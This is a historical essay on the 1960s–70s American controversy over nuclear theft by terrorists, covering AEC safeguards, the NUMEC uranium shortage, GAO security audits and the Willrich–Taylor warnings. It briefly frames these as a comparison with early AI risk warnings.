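# The 1970s alarm over nuclear theft and extortion by terrorists, and how its reception compares with that of early AI risk warnings

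## What could be stolen, and who guarded it, before 1970

In the early 1970s a few American specialists warned that terrorists could steal plutonium or enriched uranium from the civilian nuclear industry and make a crude atomic bomb. Theodore Taylor, a physicist who had designed nuclear weapons for the US government, and the lawyer Mason Willrich argued this publicly in 1973 and 1974. Brian Jenkins, who studied terrorism at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, asked whether terrorists would want such a weapon. The controversy lasted through the decade, during which the government rewrote its rules on guarding nuclear material.

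Researchers have similarly warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. In both cases, specialists described a disaster that had not yet happened. The reception of the two alarms can be compared by asking who gave the warning, whether outsiders could check it, what officials did first, which event changed opinion, and how long binding rules took. The nuclear story starts with the material and the agency responsible for it.

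### Plutonium and highly enriched uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in weight. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which can. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to a few per cent, which cannot be used in a bomb without much further enrichment. In the 1960s that required an industrial plant on a scale that only governments had built. Highly enriched uranium has a large share of uranium-235, over 90 per cent in some naval reactor fuel and some research fuel, and some of it can be used in a weapon without further enrichment.

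In a uranium reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, among waste products so radioactive that a thief could hardly handle them. A reprocessing plant separates the plutonium chemically, which removes that protection. American law classes both plutonium and highly enriched uranium as "special nuclear material", a term that also covers low-enriched uranium.

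Most of the dangerous material belonged to the military programme. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, described the system in its 1977 *Description of Safeguards Technology and Procedures*. OTA reported that government reactors at Savannah River made plutonium, a site at Hanford processed and stored it, an enrichment plant in Ohio produced highly enriched uranium, and the weapons laboratories and factories held one or both materials.

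Private companies were involved mainly as suppliers, making government uranium into fuel. At the end of 1975, licensees (private organisations licensed by the government to hold nuclear material) had about 34,400 kg of uranium enriched above 80 per cent, spread over 138 locations. Commercial work accounted for only about 6 per cent of the highly enriched uranium in private plants. The licensees probably held less than 1,000 kg of plutonium. Carriers made between 1,000 and 1,500 shipments of significant amounts of weapon-usable material a year, of which fewer than 100 were privately owned. These figures are from a few years after 1970, when the purely commercial share was still small.

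The industry expected much more plutonium to enter commercial use. Under plutonium recycle, a company would extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel and put it into fresh fuel. Private companies would handle the plutonium at every stage, from the reprocessing plant to the fuel factory to the reactors. Breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they burn, would depend entirely on the same traffic. A large power reactor makes roughly 200 kg of plutonium a year. In mid-1976, by OTA's count, the United States had 57 operable power reactors, 73 under construction and 79 planned. If all of them ran and the industry recycled all their plutonium, some 40,000 kg a year would pass through commercial plants, which then held 1,000 kg or less, mostly in vaults. Congress and the public were still arguing over recycle and the breeder when OTA wrote.

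### The AEC's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took charge of the American nuclear programme in 1947 and had little need to worry about theft in its first years. *Cornerback Security*, by the journalist Wolf (1981), describes security then as an extension of wartime secrecy, meant to keep knowledge of the bomb from the Soviet bloc. The government owned all special nuclear material in the country and kept nearly all of it in its own plants, where contractors followed the AEC's accounting and security instructions.

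The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private industry and told the AEC both to encourage firms to enter it and to regulate them, with power to issue any rule it thought necessary against loss or diversion. The same five commissioners did both jobs. A staff list in *Review of Accountability Controls Over Special Nuclear Materials* (1967), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), separates "Operating and Promotional Functions" from "Licensing and Regulatory Functions" but puts both under one chairman, the chemist Glenn Seaborg. The AEC also owned the material, which it leased to companies, and gave them much of their work. Private ownership became legal only in 1964.

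When the AEC wrote its first regulations for licensees in 1955, it considered requiring guards and stock controls but decided against both. It reasoned that a prudent businessman would look after nuclear material anyway, because it was expensive, he would have to pay for any he lost, and the Act threatened heavy criminal penalties. GAO's *Improvements Needed in the Program for the Protection of Special Nuclear Material*, published in 1973, values a pound of plutonium at about $4,550 and a pound of uranium at between $1,080 and $6,000, depending on its isotopes. The 1955 regulations dealt mainly with radiation hazards and required licensees only to keep records of what they received, held and passed on.

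Price gives an owner a reason to prevent only those losses that cost more than prevention, and a company with a messy process may find it cheaper to pay for some missing uranium than to trace it. Price also doesn't measure what the material is worth to someone who wants a bomb, and the scheme assumed that the licensee was honest. *System Design and Evaluation for National Safeguards Systems*, written in the mid-1970s by three engineers and officials, Bennett, Murphey and Sherr, describes the early emphasis as managing a valuable economic resource and protecting against accidents. Concern with deliberate acts came later.

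The policy also shaped the AEC's inspections. Its teams visited licensees to check their stocks, but the AEC had published no standards for them to apply. As late as January 1966, AEC headquarters advised its field offices that they might tolerate lapses at a company paying for its own losses that they would not accept at a government plant. Headquarters added that comments on how such a company managed its inventory were "not appropriate".

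### How the bookkeeping worked

The AEC did have material accountancy, which relied on measurement and worked much like stocktaking in a shop. In American usage of the 1970s, "safeguards" covered every measure against the theft, loss or diversion of nuclear material and against sabotage. These measures included both material accountancy and physical protection, which consisted of guards, fences, alarms and searches.

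A plant starts a period with an opening stock that its staff have weighed and analysed. They add everything that arrives and subtract everything that leaves, including losses they know of, such as uranium in waste water. That gives the book inventory, the amount that ought to be on the premises. Then they measure what is actually there. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − known losses − closing stock = material unaccounted for

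A figure above zero does not prove theft. GAO attributed such differences to uncertain measurements, unnoticed losses and mistakes in the records. Uranium settles in filters and pipes, and scrap is hard to sample because it is not uniform. The figure can also fall below zero, when a plant finds more material than it should have. Accountants calculate a limit of error, which is how far measurement error alone could move the figure from zero. It is usually set so that a plant with nothing missing would stay inside it 19 times out of 20.

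A hypothetical plant opens the year with 300 kg of highly enriched uranium and receives 1,700 kg, so it handles 2,000 kg. It ships 1,600 kg and has no known losses, so 400 kg should remain. The staff find 392 kg, leaving 8 kg unaccounted for. If the limit of error is 0.5 per cent of the amount handled, or 10 kg, the shortfall is within it. The manager therefore has no statistical reason to suspect anything, even if an employee stole the 8 kg.

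Ten kilograms is twice the 5 kg threshold in the AEC's first physical protection rules, from 1970. A thief could therefore take an amount that the AEC itself thought worth guarding without the theft showing in the accounts of such a plant. The problem also grows with the industry. With measurements of the same quality, a plant that handles 20,000 kg has a limit of error of 100 kg. Better instruments lower the percentage and more frequent stocktaking lowers the amount handled between counts, but a proper count interrupts production. OTA devoted an annex to how large a theft could fit within the limit of error. It also pointed out that such accounting showed only after some time whether the guards and other controls had worked.

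### The missing uranium at Apollo

In 1965 the AEC had to apply this method to a real shortage. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) ran a uranium plant in the small town of Apollo, Pennsylvania. Its president was Zalman Shapiro, a chemist who had worked on the reactor of the first nuclear submarine. The plant turned uranium into reactor fuel and recovered uranium from scrap, mostly for the government or its contractors.

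AEC inspectors had complained about the plant's records for years. In 1960 they first asked NUMEC to set up controls that would show where losses occurred. In 1962 a team from headquarters found that the company had taken no physical inventory for over a year and that its ledgers were incomplete. The AEC then sent the company a list of suggestions, and after a one-day visit in early 1963 called its progress very commendable. In April 1964 inspectors again found the controls inadequate. GAO later reviewed the correspondence and described a pattern in which a detailed survey found serious weaknesses, a short visit produced a compliment, and the next detailed survey found similar weaknesses.

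The largest discrepancy was on a contract for Westinghouse, which was developing fuel for a nuclear rocket engine. In September 1964 there should have been about 274 kg of uranium according to the books, but the inspectors found 186 kg. To explain the gap, NUMEC pointed to about 700 used filters that held unmeasured uranium and to waste it had buried. In the autumn of 1965 it dug up two burial pits while AEC staff watched, and recovered about 7.4 kg.

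A survey team from AEC headquarters reviewed the plant's whole history that November and found that NUMEC had lost 178 kg of uranium-235 since it began work in 1957. Known causes explained 84.2 kg. The other 93.8 kg, nearly nineteen times the 5 kg threshold of 1970, remained unexplained. The team could not trace the loss to a date or a part of the plant. Employees' transfer slips had not always reached the ledger, and supervisors had thrown away many of the production records during a strike in early 1964, in what the company called a clean-up campaign.

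NUMEC's final shortage on the Westinghouse contract was about 67 kg, and the settlement cost the company about $928,700 in cash. GAO judged that this reasonably protected the government's financial interest. By the reasoning of 1955, the system had worked because the company bore the loss, but nobody had learned where the uranium was.

The loss is established, but what happened to the missing material is disputed. The innocent explanation is that it was lost as waste. The AEC's team put the total loss at about 1.2 per cent of everything the plant had received, which was higher than other commercial plants reported but not unexpectedly so. The unexplained part comes to roughly 0.6 per cent, close to the error limit in the invented example. NUMEC called the Westinghouse job extremely dirty and dusty, and a Westinghouse official agreed that nobody had comparable experience. GAO found no evidence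 of diversion and saw no reason to question the AEC's view.

These findings are weaker evidence than they seem, because hardly anyone had looked for a thief. In February 1966 Seaborg told the AEC's congressional oversight committee that a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) inquiry was not warranted. FBI agents interviewed Shapiro that June to find out whether he should have registered as a foreign agent, but they did not ask him about the missing uranium.

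Suspicion fell on Israel, which Shapiro strongly supported and where NUMEC had a joint venture. Mattson explains the grounds for it in *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of released government documents with commentary. In 1968 the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) asked for an investigation of Shapiro. That September four Israelis with ties to their country's intelligence services visited the plant, officially to discuss small plutonium-powered generators. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in early 1965 he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like canisters of uranium onto a truck. Seaborg wrote in his diary in 1978 that the CIA had found American highly enriched uranium near Israel's nuclear site at Dimona.

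However, Shapiro denied the allegation, and the Justice Department decided not to prosecute him. The witness spoke fifteen years after the event, and the CIA has released little of the evidence behind its claim, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that government investigators had acknowledged no meaningful match between the traces at Dimona and the Apollo uranium. Mattson rejects Hersh's assertion, but he himself calls the evidence in the case strong but not incontrovertible.

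Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, wrote that they were persuaded it did. Victor Gilinsky had been a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in 1975, and in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored* he put the theft beyond reasonable doubt. The government has never taken that position. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) found that a once-secret 1978 review only highlighted the mystery. Also in 1978, Clifford Smith, the NRC's head of safeguards, repeated the official position on Apollo and on a similar shortage at a plant in Erwin, Tennessee. He wrote in *Response to Recommendation from the OIA/OGC "Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations"* that there was no conclusive evidence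 that a diversion "either did or did not take place".

If there was a theft at Apollo, the thief was a government with help from inside the company. The AEC's accounting system assumed that companies would not take part in such a theft. In February 1966, according to minutes that Mattson reproduces, AEC staff told the commissioners that the system relied on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might not reveal a deliberate, systematic diversion.

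Three months later the AEC stopped assuming that the material's price was enough to protect it. Rules it approved in January 1967 required larger holders to put their accounting procedures in writing and count their stock at least once a year. The rules improved accounting but left guarding to the companies. On a Friday in January 1968 an inspector at the National Lead Company in New York left two wrapped plates of highly enriched uranium fuel on his desk for the weekend. On Monday they were gone, and the FBI never found a suspect. The plates held about 53 grams of uranium-235, a tiny fraction of what a bomb needs, and even the later rules would not have required a guard for them. Rules on physical protection took effect only in July 1970. Until then the AEC had little besides its accounts to go on, so it could report that it had no evidence of a theft but could not say that nothing was missing.

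## Warnings inside the government, 1966 to 1973

The AEC began to doubt its old policy on theft in 1966, while its staff were still trying to explain the uranium missing at Apollo. That same year, Theodore Taylor was working at the Pentagon and losing his faith in nuclear weapons. Over the next seven years, outside advisers, congressional auditors and at least one AEC commissioner voiced the same worry about stolen material. The AEC accepted much of the argument well before companies changed how they guarded their plants.

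### Taylor's change of mind

Taylor failed his preliminary doctoral examinations at Berkeley and then went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs. He proved gifted at designing fission bombs, which draw their energy from splitting uranium or plutonium. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*, his designs included the smallest fission bomb ever built, the 50-pound Davy Crockett, and the largest. In 1956 he moved to a private company, General Atomic, and designed a small research reactor that shuts itself down if someone removes its control rods. From 1958 he led Project Orion, a plan to drive a spaceship with nuclear explosions, which ended after the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in space. He then joined the Defense Atomic Support Agency, the Pentagon body that handled nuclear weapons matters for the armed forces.

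He therefore knew both bombs and civilian reactors firsthand. But he had worked on bombs at a national laboratory, which showed him more clearly what was physically possible than what a small group could manage on its own. That difference became a main point of dispute once the argument was public.

In a 1996 essay reprinted in *In Memoriam—Ted Taylor* (Feiveson, 2005), Taylor wrote that he had worked on nuclear weapons and promoted them for some 15 years before he did "an about-face" in 1966, in the middle of his Pentagon job. He took much longer to reject nuclear power, and did so completely only in about 1980. When he began to press for better protection of nuclear fuel, he had not yet turned against the nuclear power industry.

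His concern with theft came from what he knew about small bombs. According to the Linda Hall Library, he saw the stock of material growing and doubted that anyone was keeping proper track of it. The AEC's own staff had raised similar doubts with the commissioners in February 1966.

Taylor later worked as a consultant on the problem. *International Safeguards Against Non-Government Nuclear Theft*, a law article by Coleman from the mid-1970s, lists Taylor's clients as the AEC, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. His private exchanges with individual officials are far less well documented than what the AEC itself wrote and did. As a consultant to the AEC, he at least had access to its officials, and its papers from 1967 onwards give a good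 idea of how they would have received his warning.

### The Lumb panel

In July 1966 the AEC appointed seven people from outside the government to review its safeguards. The chairman was Ralph Lumb, who ran a nuclear research centre in Buffalo, New York. Lumb (1967), in *AEC Safeguards Committee Activities*, recalled that Seaborg convened the group on 5 August and asked for an independent appraisal of how the AEC protected material at home and abroad. He thought the membership extremely well balanced. The other members were a lawyer, a retired partner of the accountants Price Waterhouse, and managers from Westinghouse, the engineering firm Bechtel, a Pennsylvania power company and a nuclear contractor in Idaho. Several worked for the kind of company that stricter rules would burden, and none was a police or intelligence officer.

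In its March 1967 report, the panel dealt mostly with governments that might divert civilian material to weapons, but it also told the AEC to design safeguards with terrorist and criminal groups in mind. The members thought such groups were more likely to steal finished weapons or components than to take material from civilian plants. But they expected a black market to develop and thought it might draw criminals to civilian material. They also said that political and social restraints would not influence terrorists.

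To deal with such people, the panel proposed heavier prison sentences and rewards for informers. These measures were better suited to deterring thieves who wanted money than thieves with a cause. Coleman later objected that terrorists who were willing to die carrying out bombings and kidnappings would hardly fear prison.

The panel's other recommendations were more practical. It wanted the AEC to set minimum standards of physical protection instead of relying mainly on the material's price. It also proposed security clearances for everyone with access to more than 5 kg, a single office to run safeguards, and limits on material unaccounted for, with an investigation whenever a plant exceeded them. It conceded that accounting alone would never be enough.

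The AEC released the recommendations on 5 May 1967 and put the full report in its public reading room. Three days later a New Zealand newspaper printed the N.Z. Press Association's *A-Bomb Black Market Feared*, which relayed a New York Times story about the fear that terrorists or criminals would secretly make atomic weapons. Feiveson wrote that the journalist John McPhee's 1974 book about Taylor was the first to raise the danger "publicly and dramatically". It may have been the first to do so dramatically, but newspapers had carried the warning seven years earlier.

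The chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, requested an audit of the Apollo company's accounts in September 1966. GAO (1967) reported to him that it had also reviewed two other licensees.

The AEC slowly adopted some of the panel's advice. In January 1969 it asked Congress to raise the maximum sentence from five years to ten for diverting material without intent to harm the United States, and Congress soon did so. Standards for physical protection took effect in July 1970, more than three years after the panel had asked for them. The AEC did not introduce a general requirement for security clearances, and in 1971 one of its inspectors still counted the clearances at one plant as exceeding the requirements. Coleman expected companies to object to the cost of clearances and unions to object that they breached agreed employment practices.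 He also cited a Westinghouse manager on the difficulty of screening for firms that had committed to hiring the long-term unemployed.

### A commissioner's warning and a hoax

In 1969 Clarence Larson, one of the AEC's five commissioners, described at a symposium how a black market might start. He imagined someone stealing nuclear material in amounts small enough for the owner to accept the loss. Once a source existed, he argued, "a supply-stimulated market for such illicit materials is bound to develop". Buyers would encourage more and larger thefts, and the trade would grow extremely fast.

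Larson's argument undermined the 1955 policy, which let the AEC tolerate a loss as long as the company paid for it. He said these tolerated losses were dangerous because they would create a market for stolen material. He had no evidence that such a market existed, and several years later Coleman still thought the chances of one developing at that time were slim. Larson also emphasized the economic burden on the industry and the threat to national security, but did not consider what a terrorist might do with the material.

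*Who you gonna call?*, a history thesis (Oman, 2014), traces a series of secret American intelligence estimates of the danger that an enemy might smuggle nuclear weapons into the country. In 1968 the analysts judged that someone could bring a weapon of up to 2,000 pounds across the border by ordinary transport without great difficulty. They had the Soviet Union and China in mind, and expected the Soviet Union to try it only as part of a larger attack. They revisited the subject in 1970 but did not make terrorists the focus until 1976. The AEC's advisers and Larson had therefore seen a danger that the agencies responsible for judging threats had not yet studied in that form.

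In October 1970 the city of Orlando, Florida, received a letter from someone who threatened to destroy it with a hydrogen bomb unless he got $1 million and safe passage out of the country. He enclosed a diagram, and an Air Force armament officer told the police that the device would probably work. City officials asked the AEC whether any material was missing. According to Coleman, the AEC could only assure them that no shipments were missing and nobody had openly taken anything. The officials had already collected the money when the police found the writer, a 14-year-old honours student. He had no uranium, but the AEC could not rule out from its books that someone else had removed some a little at a time.

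### The study of 1971

On 4 September 1970, a month before the Orlando letter, the AEC's general manager set up a task force on the management of special nuclear material, with a subgroup on physical protection. An AEC study in August 1971 stated that as long as significant quantities of the material were in use, there would be "a distinct probability" that someone would steal, lose or misuse some of it. According to the study, the risk rose with the volume of material, the number of firms handling it and the difficulty of measuring it.

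The subgroup reported in September and recommended stronger physical protection against a variety of threats, clearer and fuller rules, tighter control over access to the material, better inspections, research on protective devices and closer contact with the police. When GAO auditors visited the plants between May and August 1972, the AEC had drafted some new requirements but published none, so licensees were still working under the 1970 rules eleven months after the subgroup's report.

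### What the auditors found

GAO published its findings in November 1973. In March of that year, 592 organisations had the AEC's permission to hold special nuclear material. Of these, 504 were licensees, 56 were government contractors, and 32 were both. Only 95 had to follow the physical protection rules. The rest held less than 5 kg, or material that the AEC did not consider strategically important, and needed only the normal precautions against radiation.

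These numbers were less alarming than they looked. No exempt organisation held enough suitable material for a crude weapon, by the AEC's estimate of what one required, although a thief could have combined the stocks of several. GAO also repeated an AEC forecast that the country would need over a million kilograms of special nuclear material a year by 1980, but most of that must have been low-enriched uranium for power reactors.

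The auditors found more telling evidence inside the three plants they chose, which held both licensed and government material and so had to follow two sets of rules. They did not name the plants because all three held classified material.

The plant called licensee A had four guards, with one on duty at a time. From his post he could see two of the four sides of the fence, and a building blocked his view of about 80 per cent of the main plant area. None of the four had met the AEC's standard with a revolver. The AEC replied that they were "watchmen" and did not have to meet it, although the company called them guards. The fence had 13 weak points, including a lock that opened when pulled.

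A prefabricated shed sixteen feet inside this fence held some of the most sensitive material. Its steel panels were less than half a millimetre thick. An auditor removed five screws from one panel in under a minute with an adjustable wrench, and made a 19-inch cut in a sample panel within 30 seconds with ordinary tin cutters. The alarms on the storage buildings were red lights on the roofs, and the guard could not see the shed's alarmed doors from his post. An auditor could switch off one alarm from outside by pushing a pencil through the gap beside the door. A single overhead cable carried all outside calls, and the plant had no plan for what to do during a theft.

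At licensee B the auditors found a hole in the rear wall behind a screen and a sheet of plasterboard. One man opened the screen in 15 seconds without tools. The storeroom behind it was locked but had no alarm, and it held significant quantities of material in half-gallon containers. The company cemented the hole shut within an hour of the visit. Elsewhere in the building someone had propped a door open with a brick. Only three of the eleven men in the guard force had qualified with their weapons. The auditors set off one of the plant's two alarms and waited about half an hour, but nobody came. The company relied on numbered seals to show whether anyone had used certain doors and gates, but only five of the ten seal numbers matched its records.

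The third plant was reasonably secure. It had thick concrete vaults and motion alarms, and the local police would send a car if the plant missed an hourly call. When the auditors tested this by having the plant miss a call, the police tried to telephone within 15 minutes and then sent a car, but it went to the wrong site, 14 miles away. The plant's guards did not search employees, because managers feared it would hurt morale, so the plant remained vulnerable to insiders (employees or guards who help with a theft).

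The three plants show what AEC inspections could miss, though they are too few to give a rate for the whole industry, and GAO did not claim that they were typical. In June 1972 AEC inspectors wrote that security measures at licensee A "meet or exceed AEC requirements", and they rated its physical barriers and storage as good. That month GAO's auditors told AEC regulators what they had seen there. Regulatory inspectors went back in July and confirmed that the fence was vulnerable, the guards were poorly supervised and many of the doors and locks were broken. They recorded two breaches of the rules and noted that several of the defects the auditors had reported were not breaches.

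The AEC suggested that conditions might have changed between its inspections and the audit. That could explain a broken lock but not the thin steel shed, which was a permanent building. The 1970 rules were part of the problem because they allowed a company to store nuclear material in a locked building of brick, concrete, steel or something similar that would prevent or impede entry. An inspector could approve a steel building without considering how long it would delay someone with tin cutters.

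Inspections were also divided. The AEC's director of regulation was responsible for licensed material and its general manager for government material, even when both were in the same building. Because they lacked staff, the regulators had never inspected security at licensee B before the audit. The Lumb panel had asked for a single office five years earlier.

GAO mainly criticized the AEC for never defining what a plant's protection had to be able to do. New objectives, drafted after the auditors' visits, required that nobody be able to steal the most important material except by "launching a significant armed attack", but did not specify how large an attack counted as significant. The industry also complained that the threat was undefined. Commenting on proposed rules in 1973, one trade body accepted the need to stop vandals and occasional intruders but objected to heavy spending against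 "an unnamed and ill-defined threat". The AEC agreed with the auditors' recommendations, but the argument over the size of the threat continued during rule-making in the following years.

### What Munich changed

On 5 September 1972 Palestinian gunmen took Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics, and eleven Israelis died. In the NRC's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, agency historians Walker and Wellock (2010) describe Munich as perhaps the most shocking in a wave of terrorist attacks that made people take the theft of nuclear material more seriously. They cite public warnings by nuclear experts as another reason the AEC, and then the NRC, tightened the rules.

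Munich can explain only part of the AEC's move toward stricter rules. By the time of the attack, the AEC had known for a year that its rules needed strengthening and had drafts in hand, and auditors had shown its regulators the holes in the fences. It published proposed amendments for licensees in February 1973, five months after Munich. This was quick compared with the previous six years, and the attack may well have sped it up, but pressure from GAO would have had the same effect, as would changes at the top. James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg as chairman in August 1971, told the industry that October that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's battles and would act as a referee serving the public interest.

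Munich's influence is easier to see in the kind of attacker the AEC had in mind. The 1970 rules, which required patrols every four hours, were suited to stopping a burglar or a dishonest worker. Under the new objective, only a serious armed assault should be able to overcome a plant's defences. The written record does not prove that Munich caused this change, but the attack had shown that a small, organised team would storm a guarded site and accept being killed. Coleman repeated a 1973 magazine report that hijackers had already taken at least one airliner to Cuba with enough nuclear material for a bomb on board, which neither they nor the Cubans noticed.

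### Was Taylor ignored?

Taylor was not alone in his warnings, and the AEC did not ignore him. It hired him, and in the year of his conversion it appointed a panel that later warned about terrorists. One of its commissioners predicted a black market, and its staff wrote of a distinct probability of theft. By 1973 the AEC had conceded his central technical claim, telling GAO that people with the right expertise and resources could make a crude weapon from an amount of material that one person could carry.

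The AEC accepted the warnings much sooner than it acted on them. In the more than six and a half years between the Lumb report and the publication of the audit, it produced one set of physical protection rules. The auditors found a plant that inspectors had certified as compliant even though a man could cut into the store in under a minute. By June 1973 five licensees had received stricter individual conditions, but the three audited plants had not, because their licences had not come up for renewal. The AEC's security staff were considering a goal of detecting the removal of a single gram of plutonium while licensees did not have to search anyone leaving a plant.

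Officials had reasons to delay other than indifference or a belief that Taylor was wrong. No one had shown that a theft had taken place, better security cost companies money, and nobody could say how strong an attacker to plan for. The AEC was also still responsible for promoting the companies it regulated.

Outsiders could check only part of what Taylor was saying. Whether a small group could build a bomb depended on knowledge that the government kept secret, so the public had to trust either him or the officials. Anyone allowed onto a site could inspect its fences, though, and GAO's auditors did so without any expertise in weapons. Their photographs and timings gave Congress evidence about the guarding that did not depend on Taylor's word.

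By then he had moved beyond private advice. In a 1972 conference volume on preventing nuclear theft, he estimated that American civilian stocks already included several thousand kilograms of weapon-usable material that a thief could safely carry off, and he thought stocks abroad were similar. These papers reached specialists in government and industry, the same people who had heard the Lumb panel and Larson. He and Willrich then wrote a book to make the case to a wider audience.

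## The case Willrich and Taylor put to the public, 1973 and 1974

On 10 August 1973 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* devoted an hour of prime time to the danger of nuclear theft. GAO published its audit in November, and in December *The New Yorker* ran a profile of Taylor by the journalist John McPhee. On 7 April 1974 Taylor and Mason Willrich published their book, *Nuclear Theft*. Mabry (1976), a US Navy lieutenant's thesis with the same main title, listed most of these among the events that brought the subject to Congress and the public. Specialists had discussed the danger for seven years before it became a public controversy over these eight months.

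Willrich, a law professor at the University of Virginia, had worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the mid-1960s and had since written or edited most of the American books on safeguards. The new book was part of a series from a Ford Foundation study of energy policy. William Higinbotham, a physicist in a Brookhaven National Laboratory group that supported the AEC's safeguards office, reviewed it with McPhee's book in *Physics Today* in November 1974. In the review, *A bomb designer's treatise, and his profile*, Higinbotham wrote that a draft had circulated inside the AEC in the autumn of 1973, so the agency had months of notice.

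### The argument of the book

In *Nuclear theft*, Willrich and Taylor (1974) argued that stealing nuclear material could let a small group threaten many lives, the order of a society and international security. They wrote that the knowledge needed for a crude bomb was public, so a bomb-maker lacked only the material, and that the industry was about to handle far more of it. They also argued that some groups would have reasons to want the material, that existing guards could not stop them, and that good protection was affordable.

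The claim about knowledge was the least new. After President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953 to share peaceful nuclear technology, the government declassified much of what it knew. It did so because private firms needed the information to build a nuclear industry, and nobody could make that information secret again.

If the knowledge was available, governments had to control the material. Willrich and Taylor's argument was more hopeful than its reputation suggests, because no terrorist group could enrich uranium or make plutonium for itself. A group would have to steal the material from one of a limited number of places, and a government that guarded those places well would not need to identify every group that might misuse it.

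The warning was mainly about the years ahead. Besides plutonium recycle and the breeder, the industry planned a new type of gas-cooled reactor that would use highly enriched uranium as fresh fuel. Higinbotham agreed that these plans would increase the amount of vulnerable material and spread it over more places. Bunn recalled in *Beyond Crises*, a history of nuclear security, that people expected scores and eventually hundreds of plutonium-fuelled reactors, with tens of thousands of workers who had direct access to separated plutonium.

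These forecasts followed the plans of the industry and the AEC, so companies could hardly reject them without rejecting their own case for building the plants. The forecasts proved too high. The physicist Bernard Feld, in a statement for the British programme *The Peaceful Atom Goes to War* (Granada Television, 1976), expected the world's power reactors to be making about 100 tons of plutonium a year within ten years. Twenty years later the figure was only about 70, according to the 1996 essay by Taylor that Feiveson reprinted, and most of the plutonium that power reactors had made was still inside spent fuel. Nobody could have known that in 1974, and a regulator who waited to find out would have written the rules after the plants opened.

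Willrich and Taylor had less evidence about motive than about any other part of their case. A group might want a bomb to kill people, or only to extort money or concessions. Extortion would not require setting the bomb off, and stolen material and a plausible drawing could be enough. The Orlando hoax had shown this, but a schoolboy's letter is poor evidence that anyone intended to build a real bomb. Brian Jenkins would soon make terrorists' aims his main question.

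The auditors had already collected better evidence on guarding than two private authors could. Bunn gives further examples from the period. An official report included a photograph of canisters holding 48 kg of highly enriched uranium, sitting unguarded on an airport trolley before a flight. That is more than nine times the amount that required protection under the AEC's 1970 rules. The reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York, had enough separated plutonium for many bombs, with one guard during the day and none at night. Five days after the book came out, GAO sent Congress a second report, which criticised the AEC's protection of nuclear material in transit as inadequate.

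Willrich and Taylor expected good protection to cost little if the government planned it at once. Most of the plutonium industry did not yet exist, and designing a vault into a new plant costs far less than rebuilding an old one. They wanted the AEC to draw up a detailed protection system for each fuel cycle, meaning each type of reactor together with the plants that supplied it and handled its waste. Each cycle had different weak points. The gas-cooled reactor's fresh fuel contained weapon-usable uranium, while an ordinary reactor's plutonium became vulnerable to theft only at the reprocessing plant.

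Higinbotham accepted the estimate. He thought the terrorist threat could be made very low while affecting the price of electricity far less than the recent jump in oil prices had. Neither he nor Willrich and Taylor could test this, since nobody had yet built such a system. Industry disagreed, but its objections were weak evidence about cost, because each time the rules were later tightened, companies complained that the new requirements were needlessly expensive and the old ones sufficient. Bunn found that their satisfaction with existing security was "completely independent" of what that security actually was.

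A better objection is that the estimate counted only money. Taylor came close to making it on the Granada programme, two years after the book. He still believed that governments could solve the terrorist problem if they had the will. But he now said that they would need much tighter security, new technical measures in nuclear power generation, and sacrifices of national sovereignty and perhaps of civil liberties. He added that the police would need something other than their normal rules to pursue a terrorist who had stolen plutonium.

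### Two supporters of nuclear power

Willrich and Taylor believed that nuclear power had a large contribution to make, and they proposed to protect the industry's material so that the industry could grow. Readers often missed this. Higinbotham recalled that a German colleague asked him about the book because the magazine *Der Spiegel* had quoted it to argue against nuclear power. He replied that the quotations must have been taken out of context.

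The misreading is easy to understand. Someone who accepted that the danger was real but doubted that the AEC would ever guard the material properly could reasonably conclude that the country should do without plutonium fuel. Willrich and Taylor made most of the argument for that conclusion themselves and rejected only the claim that adequate protection was out of reach.

Soon after McPhee's book appeared, Taylor joined Princeton University, where he worked with Feiveson and two colleagues on a study of the American breeder programme. They came to think it uneconomic and, above all, dangerous, because it depended on separating plutonium. Taylor then looked for an alternative fuel that would use uranium almost as efficiently as a breeder but be much harder to turn into weapons. He explored one based on thorium, in which the fissile uranium would already be diluted with enough ordinary uranium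 to make it useless in a bomb. He was still trying to save nuclear power some years after antinuclear campaigners had begun to quote him.

His position made him hard to dismiss as an enemy of the industry. In 1977 Taylor, Willrich and Higinbotham all sat on OTA's advisory panel on nuclear proliferation and safeguards, with a member from the reactor manufacturer General Electric and one from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposed plutonium fuel. But people in the industry later stopped distinguishing critics like him from its enemies. At a 1981 conference of safeguards professionals, Wolf found general agreement that their industry was the victim of emotional tactics, especially attempts to link nuclear power with atomic warfare.

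### What McPhee added

McPhee wrote for *The New Yorker* on subjects including tennis and oranges. He and Taylor spent a year visiting reactors, military installations and other places that might hold plutonium or enriched uranium, according to the Linda Hall Library. The magazine ran his account in instalments, and it came out as a book, *The Curve of Binding Energy*, in 1974.

Nicoll (2014), in *A Disco-era View of Atomic Terrorism*, describes two threads in the book. One is Taylor's life, from his time as a student with pacifist leanings to his growing unease about the bombs he had designed. The other is how the civilian and military nuclear industries looked after their material, often badly. Taylor's favourite illustration of what a bomb could do was the newly completed World Trade Center in New York.

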